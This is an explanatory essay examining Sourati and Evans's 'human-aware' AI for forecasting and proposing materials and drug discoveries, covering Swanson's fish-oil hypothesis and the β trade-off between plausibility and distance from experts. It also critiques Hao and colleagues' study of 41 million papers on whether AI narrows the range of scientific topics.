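Unlike the text-only model, the human-aware model includes authors, but it also drops nearly all the words in the abstracts, keeping only the materials and properties. Sourati and Evans found that walks without authors still did much better than the text-only model. They suspect that vague words in abstracts mislead the text-only model. Similarly, Tshitoyan and colleagues found that their embeddings improved when they removed abstracts from other fields. Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026), in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, also warn that such embeddings vary with the text used to train them.

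So some of the doubling in precision for energy materials comes from dropping words, and comparing walks with and without authors better shows what the authors contribute. Sourati and Evans made one such comparison with a different kind of neural network. Including authors raised its precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectrics, from 50% to 58% for ferroelectrics and from 58% to 74% for photovoltaics.

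The table, based on Wu and colleagues' results, shows the share of the top 50 picks that were hits, first with the 250,000 walks that Sourati and Evans used and then with whatever number of walks worked best.

| Test | Type of walk | 250,000 walks | Best number of walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectrics | Authors and materials (α = 1) | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Thermoelectrics | Materials only | 53.2% | 64.2% |
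| COVID-19 | Authors and materials (α = 1) | 44.4% | 48.0% |
| COVID-19 | Materials only | 33.4% | 44.2% |

Including authors helps in every row, but some of the advantage at 250,000 walks arises because that number suits walks with authors better. For COVID-19, the gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 4 when each type of walk is run the number of times that works best for it. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the signal may lie in how materials, drugs and concepts are connected, not only in where the experts are.

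Sourati and Evans found that α = 1 gave the best forecasts and α = 0 gave much worse ones. They infer that networking with colleagues without reading the literature seldom leads to discoveries. But a walk that picks only authors visits almost no materials, so removing the names leaves very little to learn from, however useful conversation may be. In both of Wu and colleagues' tests, the best results from walks that picked uniformly from each paper beat α = 1, reaching 83% for thermoelectrics and 52% for COVID-19, although the COVID-19 figure took more than 1.2 million walks.

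The balanced setting has nevertheless become the usual one. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applied the method to papers about AI, and the balanced setting was its strongest version of the hypergraph. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) used the same setting to map emerging research areas from millions of keywords.

Author data help most when few papers mention the property. Sourati and Evans explain that when a subject has a large literature, a scientist can find the promising connections just by reading, whereas in a new or thinly studied area it matters more who knows whom. But overall, the forecasts were more precise for diseases whose relevant drugs already appeared often in the literature (a correlation of 0.74 across the 100 diseases). Someone working on an obscure disease with obscure drugs might therefore gain a lot from the author data and still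 get a poor forecast.

### What counts as a hit

None of these tests required a material or drug to work. An energy material counted as a hit when an abstract first mentioned it alongside a keyword for the property, so an abstract reporting that a compound is a poor thermoelectric would count. For COVID-19, a drug counted if a registered trial involved it, whatever the result.

The COVID-19 hits show that this rewards forecasting what doctors will try. The text-only model missed 19 of the human-aware model's 21 hits, including oxygen, ethanol, calcium, iron, iodine, silver and zinc. These substances are common throughout medicine, and a trial can involve oxygen without anyone considering it a new treatment for a virus. The text-only model's own four hits were amantadine, tenofovir alafenamide, nitazoxanide and danoprevir, all drugs that companies developed against viruses or parasites. None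 of them had more than 400 mentions in the literature, while oxygen had 90,000. The human-aware model also predicted trials better than a model that used data on how drugs and the virus interact with human proteins, so leaving out data on the virus may help with such forecasts.

Sourati and Evans examine the example of progesterone most closely. Before 2020, hardly any papers connected this hormone with coronaviruses, and the text-only model ranked it 2,334th, while the human-aware model ranked it 44th. The human-aware model's walks reached progesterone through virology and immunology, then studies of how diseases differ between men and women, and finally research on the female reproductive system. Two trials soon followed. Their organisers reasoned that COVID-19 killed fewer women than men and that progesterone might calm the immune system's overreaction.

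Sourati and Evans argue that the walks followed much the same path as the doctors. Of the papers from 2015 to 2019 that one of the trials cited, 75% were among those the model had identified, and its walks had visited 60% of their authors. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 250,000 walks of up to 20 steps pass through a great many papers. The subject headings that were unusually common along the route also include swine diseases, the oestrous cycle and the artificial insemination of animals. Some of the walks therefore probably went from coronaviruses to progesterone through research on farm animals, which catch coronaviruses and whose breeders monitor progesterone. The doctors, however, started with their patients. *Progesterone therapy may improve COVID-19 outcomes for men* (2021), from Cedars-Sinai, reports that the intensive-care doctor Sara Ghandehari began her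 trial because of the gap between men and women among her sickest patients, which no paper from before 2020 could have described.

Ghandehari's trial enrolled 42 men. On a seven-point scale of how ill they were, those who received progesterone improved by a median of 1.5 points more than those who did not. That is encouraging, but the trial was small, and both doctors and patients knew who was getting the hormone. *Acute estradiol and progesterone therapy in hospitalized adults to reduce COVID-19 severity* (Lovre, Qadir and colleagues, 2024) describes the other trial, at Tulane University, which compared a combination of progesterone and estradiol with a placebo. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Estradiol and Progesterone in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* lists that trial as terminated, and Syfrah, a site that tracks trials, gives an enrolment of ten. Whether progesterone helps COVID-19 patients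 remains unclear, although in the test it counted as a success from the day the first trial was posted.

The model is also limited because it can only rank materials that appear in recent papers. Between 2001 and 2018, scientists linked 3,720 new materials to thermoelectricity, but Wu and colleagues found that only 828 of them were among the candidates. The model could not have ranked the other 78%, however good the walks were.

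### When more walks make the forecast worse

Wu and colleagues tested how the number of walks affects the forecast by training a new model at every 5,000 walks, up to 2.5 million, and repeating the whole exercise ten times. They did this for both tests and three types of walk, and measured precision for the top 50 and the top 250 picks. In all 12 combinations, precision rose to a peak and then fell, although one would expect more walks to help, or at least do no harm. The worst case was thermoelectrics with materials-only walks, where the precision of the top 50 dropped from 64% to below 20%. In their explanation, the early walks pick up the connections that matter for the property, and later ones bury them under general background links.

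The peak only becomes visible years later, when the discoveries are in, so forecasters can't use it to choose the number of walks. Wu and colleagues tried choosing the number that best recovers the materials already known to have the property, but this failed. For thermoelectrics, recovery of the known materials rose to almost 100% and stayed there while the real forecasts got worse. For COVID-19, recovery peaked too early and then fell sharply.

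Their own solution, Query–Anchor Agreement, compares two rankings of the same candidates. The first ranks them by closeness to the property, as before, and the second by closeness to "anchors", materials that scientists had linked to the property before the forecast date. COVID-19 had no such drugs, so they used drugs linked to earlier coronaviruses. If the top 500 candidates in each ranking include 200 in common, the agreement is 200/500, or 0.4. Wu and colleagues average this over several list lengths, smooth out the random variation, and choose the smallest number of walks at which agreement reaches 99% of its highest value.

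For the top 250 candidates, the forecasts chosen this way were on average 1.86 percentage points less precise than the best ones in hindsight. For the top 50, the length of list that Sourati and Evans used, the average loss of precision works out to about 8 points, and in one of the COVID-19 cases it was 14.6. The method is a reasonable guide for a laboratory that can screen hundreds of candidates, but a much less reliable one for a laboratory that can test only a few dozen.

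The anchors can also improve the ranking. Among thermoelectric candidates in the top 5% of both lists, 52% became hits, compared with 38% of those that were only close to the property. Moving the candidates on both lists up the ranking made the top 250 more precise in every setting, as long as Wu and colleagues capped the anchors' influence. But the forecast gains this accuracy by favouring materials that resemble the ones scientists already know about.

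### The scooping objection

Sourati and Evans raise the ethical concern that people could use their own system as a "scoop-machine". A well-funded laboratory could look up the most likely discoveries in someone else's field, and who is likely to make them, and get there first. They accept that this would help some scientists at the expense of others, but expect the worry to fade once everyone has such a tool, as with recommendations in internet search.

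That answer deals with only part of the unfairness, since a list of 50 promising compounds is more useful to a laboratory that can test all 50 than to one that can test three. Wide use would also create a new problem, because laboratories working from the same list would all study the same links, as Kitcher's chemists all chose method A. The forecasts would then seem to get more accurate, because a forecast counts as a hit if somebody studies the link, and a popular list would lead laboratories to study the links on it.

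It is also unclear how much time scooping would save. Sourati and Evans measured the overlap between the scientists who had worked on a property and those who had worked on a material. If 30 scientists have worked on the property, 20 on the material and 5 on both, the overlap is 5 out of 45 scientists in total, or 11%. For the energy materials and COVID-19, discoveries came clearly earlier when the overlap was larger. For the diseases the tendency was weak, with an average correlation of −0.18 among the 67 diseases where it was statistically significant. The model favours links with a large overlap, so many of its best predictions are discoveries scientists would soon have made anyway. Making them a few months early could save lives in a pandemic, but in most fields it mainly changes who gets the credit.

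Evans would rather use the model to avoid topics that many scientists already work on, but a laboratory that wants to make a discovery before its rivals has little reason to do that.

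## Proposing hypotheses that scientists would miss

The other use of human-aware AI is to find promising links that scientists are unlikely to reach soon. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such a link in 1986, before anyone could automate the search. He suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disorder, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers go into spasm. Nobody who studied Raynaud's or fish oil had proposed the treatment.

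Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's by reading published articles. According to *EpiphaNet*, an article about a later search tool, he looked up Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for articles on those two features that did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, and learned that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Different groups of scientists had published the two halves of the argument, and they did not read each other's work. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists other links he found in a similar way, including one between magnesium and migraine.

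Digiacomo, Kremer and Shah soon tested fish oil on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold set off an attack had risen from 31 minutes to 46. Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease benefited. In that group, cold no longer caused an attack in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, welcomed the trial as support for his method. The trial supports the hypothesis, at least for some patients, but one success is little evidence of how often the method works.

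Later attempts to automate the search show how much Swanson's judgement contributed. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a test using only records from before 1986, in which fish oil came 141st under one ranking rule and 128th under another. Filtering out unhelpful connecting terms raised it to 80th and 45th respectively, at best. A laboratory that tested the top 50 would have reached fish oil under only one of the eight settings. Almost any two subjects in medicine share some third term, so the hard part is deciding which indirect links are worth testing.

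### Plausible but far from the experts

Sourati and Evans set out to do on a large scale what Swanson did by hand. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) presented the first version of their method, which proposed thermoelectric materials and drugs for COVID-19. *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) extended the method to 400 other diseases, and the 2023 paper presents it alongside their forecasts.

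The algorithm gives each material two scores. The first is plausibility, the cosine similarity between the material and the property in the text-only model. That model was worse at forecasting than the human-aware one, but this matters less here because the aim is to judge the link, not to predict what people will try. Fish oil and Raynaud's could score well without ever appearing together, because both appear near words about blood flow.

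The second score is distance, the number of steps in the shortest path from the property to the material through the network of papers and authors. In the invented network from the previous section, compound X is two steps from thermoelectricity, because Okafor has worked on both. Compound Y is three steps away, through Okafor and her co-author Mehta. If no path connects a material to the property, the distance is infinite. Distance is a cruder measure than the random walks used for forecasting, because a material is two steps away whether one scientist or thirty have linked it to the field.

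An infinite number would swamp any average, so Sourati and Evans first convert both scores to ranks. If a material ranks 90th from the bottom among 99 candidates, they divide 90 by 100 to get 0.9, then find the point on a standard bell curve with 90% of the area below it, which is 1.28. A material at infinite distance simply gets a high rank. After rescaling both sets of scores to have the same average and spread, they combine them:

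final score = β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

The mixing parameter β runs from −1 to 1, and |β| is its size without the sign. At β = 0, only plausibility counts. A negative β favors materials close to the experts and so imitates the crowd, while a positive β favors materials far from them. The two scores have equal weight at β = 0.5 or −0.5, and plausibility has no weight at −1 or 1.

The table works through three invented candidates, with scores between 0 and 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

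| Candidate | Plausibility | Distance | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.45 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

X is the obvious candidate and scores highest at β = 0. Y is a little less plausible but far from anyone's expertise. It ties with X at β = 0.2, where both score 0.74, and scores higher than X at β = 0.25. Z is close to nonsense, but at β = 0.9 it scores higher than both because no one's expertise is close to it. The method is useful only if there is a range of β where candidates like Y score highest, before β is large enough to favour those like Z.

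*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), which presents this work as its authors' own, calls candidates like Y "culturally alien", meaning that scientists can understand them but are badly placed to think of them. A cognitively alien hypothesis would be one that no human scientist could understand. The hypothesis that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's was culturally alien. Any doctor could follow the reasoning once Swanson had pointed it out.

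### Waiting for scientists to catch up

If the algorithm finds links that scientists overlook, scientists should take longer to discover those links. Sourati and Evans generated 50 hypotheses for each of several values of β between −0.8 and 0.8, using papers from before 2001, or before 2020 for COVID-19. They recorded when, if ever, somebody published each link. The average wait rose with β for all three energy properties, COVID-19 and 70% of the other diseases. None of the COVID-19 drugs proposed with β above 0.4 entered a trial during the 19 months the study examined.

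These averages include only links that scientists eventually published, and there were few of those at high β. The records also stopped after 18 years, so a link that scientists would have reached in year 25 doesn't count. The cut-off probably leaves out some of the longest waits at high β, so the true increase may be larger than the measured one.

However, a long wait doesn't make a hypothesis good. Scientists could be slow to try a drug because it never occurred to them or because it looks useless, and the wait would be the same either way.

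### Testing the proposals against theory

To separate neglected ideas from poor ones, Sourati and Evans needed a measure of quality that did not depend on whether anyone had studied the link. They found one for 178 of their 404 properties. For thermoelectrics they used the calculated power factor, as Tshitoyan and colleagues had done, and for ferroelectrics the calculated strength of spontaneous polarisation. For diseases they used a network of interacting proteins, in which a drug scores well if the proteins it acts on lie close to those involved in the disease.

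Sourati and Evans report that the overlap between the algorithm's proposals and later human discoveries dropped sharply around β = 0, where the algorithm stops favouring familiar materials and begins to avoid them. The theory-based scores did not fall much until about β = 0.4. In the cases they examined, there was some value of β at which the proposals' average score exceeded that of the links scientists later published. The clearest improvement was in thermoelectrics, where the average power factor rose as β went from negative to positive. In the 2021 version, even some compounds with no path to thermoelectricity had high power factors, although nearly all the published discoveries were close to it. Sourati and Evans conclude that scientists have crowded into "overharvested" fields and that better materials lie outside them.

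Part of that climb follows from the formula, though. Plausibility has only a fifth of the total weight at β = −0.8 and all of it at β = 0, so the proposals should improve between those two points regardless of where the crowd is. A fairer test is to start at β = 0 and see what happens as the algorithm begins to avoid people.

Sourati and Evans give the figures needed to run that test on 176 diseases. Averaged over all of them, the overlap with later discoveries works out to about 15% at β = 0, 14% at 0.2 and 10% at 0.4, while the protein score averages 0.28, 0.25 and 0.19. Both fall by about a third between β = 0 and β = 0.4, though the comparison is rough because a protein score of zero doesn't mean that a drug is useless. Only 36 of the 176 diseases had a higher protein score at 0.2 than at 0, and only 18 did at 0.4. For a typical disease, then, the proposals became less familiar and less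 promising at about the same rate.

The averages conceal large differences between diseases:

| Disease | Overlap, β = 0 | Overlap, β = 0.4 | Protein score, β = 0 | Protein score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alopecia (hair loss) | 37% | 25% | 0.152 | 0.200 |
| Ascites (fluid in the abdomen) | 6% | 1% | 0.142 | 0.245 |
| Leukaemia | 21% | 9% | 0.173 | 0.023 |
| Cholestasis (blocked flow of bile) | 23% | 32% | 0.255 | 0.239 |
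| Hypertension | 3% | 9% | 0.553 | 0.361 |
| Schizophrenia | 18% | 23% | 0.659 | 0.463 |

For alopecia and ascites, the proposals overlapped less with what researchers later found and scored better, as Sourati and Evans hoped. For leukaemia, they overlapped less but scored much worse. For hypertension and schizophrenia, they overlapped more and scored worse. Overlap was higher at β = 0.4 than at 0 for 14 diseases, including seizures and asthma. For these diseases, distance in the network was a poor guide to which drugs researchers would overlook.

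### Choosing a value of β

Sourati and Evans summarise the trade-off with what they call the expectation gap. Suppose they try three values of β, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and scientists later discover 40%, 20% and none of the proposals. The average β of the discovered proposals is:

(−0.5 × 40 + 0 × 20 + 0.5 × 0) / 60 = −0.33

If 50%, 60% and 40% of the proposals are plausible according to theory, the same calculation gives an average β of −0.03 for the plausible ones. The expectation gap is the difference between the two averages, here 0.30. A positive gap means that plausibility falls more slowly than discoverability as β rises. The gap was positive for the great majority of properties. But the most alien setting in this example produced the fewest plausible hypotheses, so a positive gap doesn't show that avoiding ideas scientists would reach themselves leads to better ones.

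To find the best value of β, they multiply the chance that scientists have not discovered a proposal by the chance that an undiscovered proposal is plausible. A proposal counts as plausible if its theory score is above the average for materials that scientists discovered. The best value differed between properties, but 0.2 to 0.3 was the most consistently promising range.

For diseases, the first of these two chances hardly changes. On average, scientists had not discovered 85% of the proposals at β = 0 and 86% at β = 0.2. A drug company with a new disease would also have no theory-based results to check whether 0.2 suited that disease, unless it already had the protein data, which it could then use to choose drugs directly. Sourati and Evans recommend this direct use in their 2021 preprint, and say they kept the theoretical scores out of the selection only so that they could use them to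 evaluate the selection.

### When the crowd may be right

Sourati and Evans raise an objection to their own approach. If science worked like an efficient market, researchers would already be working on the best ideas, and the algorithm's proposals would get proportionally worse as it moved away from those ideas. The thermoelectric results don't fit that prediction. The results for the average disease come closer, although some of the decline in quality occurs because a higher β gives plausibility less weight.

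One reason scientists might avoid a link is that they tried it, it failed and nobody published the failure. The 2021 preprint calls this negative knowledge and argues that data on where experts work can help detect it. Suppose that every scientist who knows both a material and a property has a 10% chance of having tested the link privately. With 20 such scientists, the chance that none has tested it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With one, it is 90%. An unpublished link in a crowded area has therefore probably failed, while one far from the crowd is probably untested. This makes an algorithm that avoids crowded areas less likely to propose links that have already failed.

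The argument does not help if scientists can reject an idea without testing it. A chemist may know that a compound with an excellent calculated power factor decomposes at the temperature of a car exhaust, or that making it requires a poisonous gas. Neither score accounts for cost or safety. *The Alien Space of Science* warns that a combination of ideas that a community avoids for ethical reasons, or because it could help someone build a weapon, will look just like an overlooked opportunity. The paper therefore applies its method only to literature where recombining published ideas carries little risk.

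The theory-based scores are also weaker evidence than an experiment. Sourati and Evans describe them as conservative, because scientists built the theories and could have consulted them too. But a drug that acts on the right proteins may make the disease worse, and a good thermoelectric must conduct heat poorly as well as have a high power factor. Many materials also had no score. Of the roughly 12,600 materials that appeared in papers from 1996 to 2000, only about 3,500 had a calculated power factor. For ferroelectrics, only 167 of the 2,551 materials considered had a score, and Sourati and Evans counted the rest as zero.

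None of the three papers reports making any of the proposed materials or giving any of the proposed drugs to a patient. The fish oil trial, which tested a hypothesis that Swanson chose himself, is still the closest thing to a direct test of the general idea.

### Beyond materials and drugs

The algorithm handles only one kind of hypothesis, that a certain material has a certain property. It can't propose that one gene switches on another, or suggest a new way to run an experiment. It also uses co-authorship as its only measure of who knows whom, so it misses the connection between two scientists who work on the same corridor but have never written a paper together.

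*The Alien Space of Science* extends the approach to methods. The team broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way to evaluate a system, and searched for promising combinations of three. Shortest paths did not work here because machine learning researchers publish so widely that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. The team instead trained one model to judge whether ideas could plausibly belong in the same paper, and another to judge whether any group of authors was in a position to combine them. A parameter β again sets the balance between the two.

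They tested the approach by building it from papers published before 2025 and ranking all 1.14 million combinations of three ideas. They then checked how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. There were 2,424 combinations from 2025 to find, including 1,411 whose ideas no earlier paper had brought together.

| Weight on avoiding people | Combinations found | Of which new |
|---|---|---|
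| β = 0 | 762 | 29 |
| β = 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| β = 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Picking at random would have found about 21 combinations, 12 of them new. Moderate avoidance raised the number of new combinations found from 29 to 40, but missed many familiar ones. Unlike the theory-based scores, this result supports the method with work that researchers actually carried out. One of the papers, *Judge Decoding*, proposed a way to make language models generate text faster. Its combination of ideas ranked 1,489th at β = 0 and first at β = 0.5.

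But a method for finding what scientists would miss is hard to test by checking what scientists did. Somebody thought of all 40 new combinations within a year. The test counts a combination that nobody would think of for 20 years as a failure, the same as it would a worthless one.

The team also gave ten of its ideas to an automated system that ran small computing experiments and wrote reports. An AI judge ranked these reports well above those from random combinations, with an average percentile of 63 against 30. Ten ideas are too few to show how often such proposals succeed, but experiments like these are far cheaper than making a new compound, so AI research may be the first field in which anyone can test them in large numbers.

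### One tool with many users

If 100 laboratories used the algorithm to look for thermoelectric materials, with the same papers and β set to 0.25, they would all receive the same 50 materials, chosen because nobody was working on them. The laboratories would then crowd around those materials, and some would waste months on a compound that another had already tested. The algorithm would eventually account for this work, since each new paper shortens the path between the material and the property, but papers take a year or more to appear.

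Sourati and Evans don't deal with this possibility. They tested the model on past scientists who never saw its lists, so the lists had no effect on what scientists studied. In a real deployment, either the model would need a record of which hypotheses it had already given to other people, or laboratories would have to draw different candidates from a longer list. Using a different β in each laboratory would help only a little, because neighbouring values produce similar rankings.

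## What 41 million papers show about AI and the range of topics

James Evans also helped to run the largest study of what happens to research when scientists use AI. He worked with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li in Beijing to compare papers that used AI with papers that did not, among 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025. The final version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Hao and colleagues concluded that AI advances the careers of the scientists who use it and narrows the focus of science as a whole. They have good evidence that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but much weaker evidence that science itself has narrowed.

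### Finding the papers that used AI

The papers come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team wanted to know what happens when scientists in other fields adopt AI methods, so it left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop them.

To find the AI papers, the researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise them from their titles and abstracts. They first used papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences as examples of AI research, and a random 1% of the remaining papers as examples of other research. They then used the model to find more journals that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again with papers from those.

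Twelve experts checked the results by labelling 1,320 papers, with three experts to each paper. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1-score of 0.875. This score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall, the share of AI papers that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 80 papers use AI and the model flags 80 papers, 70 of them correctly. Precision, recall and the F1-score are then all 70/80, or 0.875.

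In the full collection, the model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Because AI papers are so rare, wrongly flagging just one ordinary paper in 1,000 would mean that about 41,000 of the flagged papers (13%) were mistakes, and a sample of 1,320 is too small to rule that out. The model wrongly flagged a geoscience paper, for example, that used the word "deep" to describe uncertainty, not neural networks. The model also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't mention, so a chemist who used ChatGPT to write code but didn't mention it there would count as a non-user.

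"AI" here covers a broad range of methods. The most common include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. The team divided the period into three eras: machine learning (up to 2014), deep learning (2015 to 2022) and generative AI (from 2023). Their data stop in early 2025, and they call their results for the last era preliminary. The findings are therefore mostly about software that recognises patterns in data. Studies of papers and grant applications written since ChatGPT are a better guide to language models.

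### Careers with and without AI

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, AI users averaged 183 citations a year and other researchers 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project sooner, after 7.33 years on average instead of 8.70, counting the last author of a paper as its leader. But teams that used AI averaged only 1.99 junior scientists per paper, compared with 2.89 for other teams.

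These gaps don't show how much AI helped. The career analysis counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user, and people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of involving AI, a scientist with two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as a user, and one with 100 papers a 53% chance. AI users would therefore look more productive even if AI had no effect.

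For a fairer comparison, the team matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records up to that point but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing about 10% more papers a year and receiving 24% more citations. The advantage remains but is far smaller, and some of it may come from differences that don't appear in a publication record, such as working in a richer laboratory.

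### Knowledge extent and entropy

The team compared the range of topics by using SPECTER 2.0, a model trained on scientific papers, to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. The centre of a batch of papers is the average of their embeddings. The batch's knowledge extent is the distance from this centre to the furthest paper.

The team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The batches were equal in size because a larger batch is more likely to contain a very unusual paper. The median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the others. AI papers had a smaller extent in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

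The 4.63% is a difference in distance, although Hao and colleagues describe it as a contraction in the "volume" of topics. Shortening the radius by 4.63% would reduce a circle's area by 9% and remove practically all the volume of a ball in 768 dimensions. So the figure doesn't mean that AI users neglect one topic in 22.

Knowledge extent depends only on the edge of a batch, so the team also calculated entropy, which measures how evenly papers are spread. The usual formula divides the space into regions and uses the share of papers, *p*, in each:

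entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all regions)

If four regions each hold 25% of the papers, the entropy is 2. If one region holds 85% and the others hold 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85. AI papers had lower entropy in all six sciences, so they were more concentrated on certain problems.

### How far one paper can move the result

Because knowledge extent is a maximum, a single paper can determine it. Four papers at the corners of a square, at (0,0), (2,0), (2,2) and (0,2), have their centre at (1,1), and each is 1.41 from it. Adding a fifth paper at (10,1) moves the centre to (2.8,1) and raises the extent from 1.41 to 7.2. The table also covers larger batches and gives the average distance from the centre for comparison.

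| Batch | Knowledge extent | Average distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 papers, one at each corner | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| The same 4 and one at (10,1) | 7.20 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 papers, 250 at each corner | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| The same 1,000 and one at (10,1) | 8.99 | 1.42 |
| 996 papers at the centre and one at each corner | 1.41 | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, a single paper out of 1,001 makes the extent more than six times as large but barely changes the average. In the last row, nearly all the papers are on the same topic, yet the extent is the same as when they were evenly divided among the corners.

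Repeating the draw 1,000 times keeps a single outlier from determining the overall result, but each draw still compares its most unusual AI paper with its most unusual non-AI paper. That non-AI paper could be brilliant work by an outsider, or a paper that the catalogue has assigned to the wrong field.

Other researchers use averages. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) defines diversity as the mean distance between all pairs of papers, and *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) measures crowding by the mean distance from a paper to its 50 nearest neighbours. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the mean distance to the centre from year to year. Averages can also hide large changes in a set of papers. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated research ideas, replacing every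 paper in a set with another on the same topic reduced the similarity between the old and new centres only from 1.00 to 0.884.

The entropy result makes it more likely that AI papers really are narrower, since one odd paper among 1,000 has little effect on entropy. The team also found the same patterns in Web of Science, a separate catalogue, and in all three eras.

### From narrower papers to a narrower science

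Any set of papers that share a method may cover a narrower range of topics than a random selection. The team used titles and abstracts both to identify AI papers and to measure how far apart papers were. Biology papers that mention mice would probably also be closer together than biology papers in general, but that wouldn't show that mice had narrowed biology. A better test would compare AI papers with papers that share another widely used method, such as electron microscopy. The team did compare AI with nanotechnology, but only to see how citations to each changed over time.

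Scientists also choose AI for problems that suit it. A geologist with 100,000 satellite images has a reason to use AI that a geologist with three rare rock samples lacks. AI papers could therefore cover a narrower range of topics even if AI had not changed what anyone studied. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Even if AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, science as a whole may not be narrowing. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year on 100 topics, and AI then makes possible another 50 papers on ten of those topics. The AI papers cover only a tenth of the topics, but scientists still study all 100. The field's range would shrink only if AI drew people away from the other 90. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow whole fields over time, or individual scientists before and after they adopt AI. AI papers made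 up only 0.75% of the collection, so changes in what scientists who use AI choose to study could have had little effect on the total range so far. The effect could grow, because the share of papers using AI rose at least tenfold in each of the six sciences between 1980 and 2025.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Claims about AI and science* (2026) advised readers to treat the numbers as specific to their context and pointed out that the narrowing need not be bad. Hao and colleagues partly agree, since overlapping work can help with replication and lead to practical solutions sooner. They worry that scientists will settle for the best of the easily found explanations and miss better ones.

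Other evidence seems to point the other way. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million papers for creativity, which they define as a combination of novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI models combined existing knowledge in the most unusual ways, while those that adapted a model to their own problem introduced more new phrases.

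Both findings can be true. Ding and colleagues show that AI papers are often original individually, but together these papers can still cover a narrow range of topics. For example, a thousand medical papers may each score well for novelty because they are the first to combine a certain kind of scan with a certain neural network, yet all of them are about scans. The creativity score also depends partly on high citation counts, and AI papers attract nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers.

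### Lonely crowds

Hao and colleagues also measured how often the papers that cite an AI paper cite one another. Five papers that cite the same original form ten pairs. If two of those pairs are linked by a citation, the "follow-on engagement" is 2/10, or 20%. It was 22% lower for AI papers than for others, so if it were 20% for other papers, it would be about 16% for AI papers. The team calls the result "lonely crowds", groups of researchers who all build on one popular paper and take little notice of each other.

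The papers that cited an AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics. The distance from the original paper to the most distant one citing it was 3.46% larger for AI papers than for non-AI papers. The team concludes that the narrowing cannot come from AI papers inspiring a narrower range of later work.

This broader influence may partly explain the lower engagement between later papers. A malaria researcher and a plant scientist may both cite AlphaFold and have no reason to cite each other. Popularity can also lower engagement, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of papers. Ten later papers form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If each later paper cites two of the others on average in both cases, engagement falls from 44% to 21%.

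The team sees signs of duplicated work as well. They took 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same original and found that the two closest papers that did not cite each other were 77% closer together than the two closest that did. But there were more than ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of them would probably be closer by chance alone. Citations to AI papers were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for others. (This measure is 0 when all papers receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper receives them all.)

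### Looking under the streetlight

To explain why AI papers cluster, Hao and colleagues compared how much scientists use AI on different topics. AI use had almost no connection with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. It was connected with the amount of available data, which the team thinks is a major reason for the clustering. This is plausible, since most of the AI methods they studied need many examples to learn from. But the evidence is a correlation, and as Evans said in the podcast, the data exist because scientists already favoured those topics.

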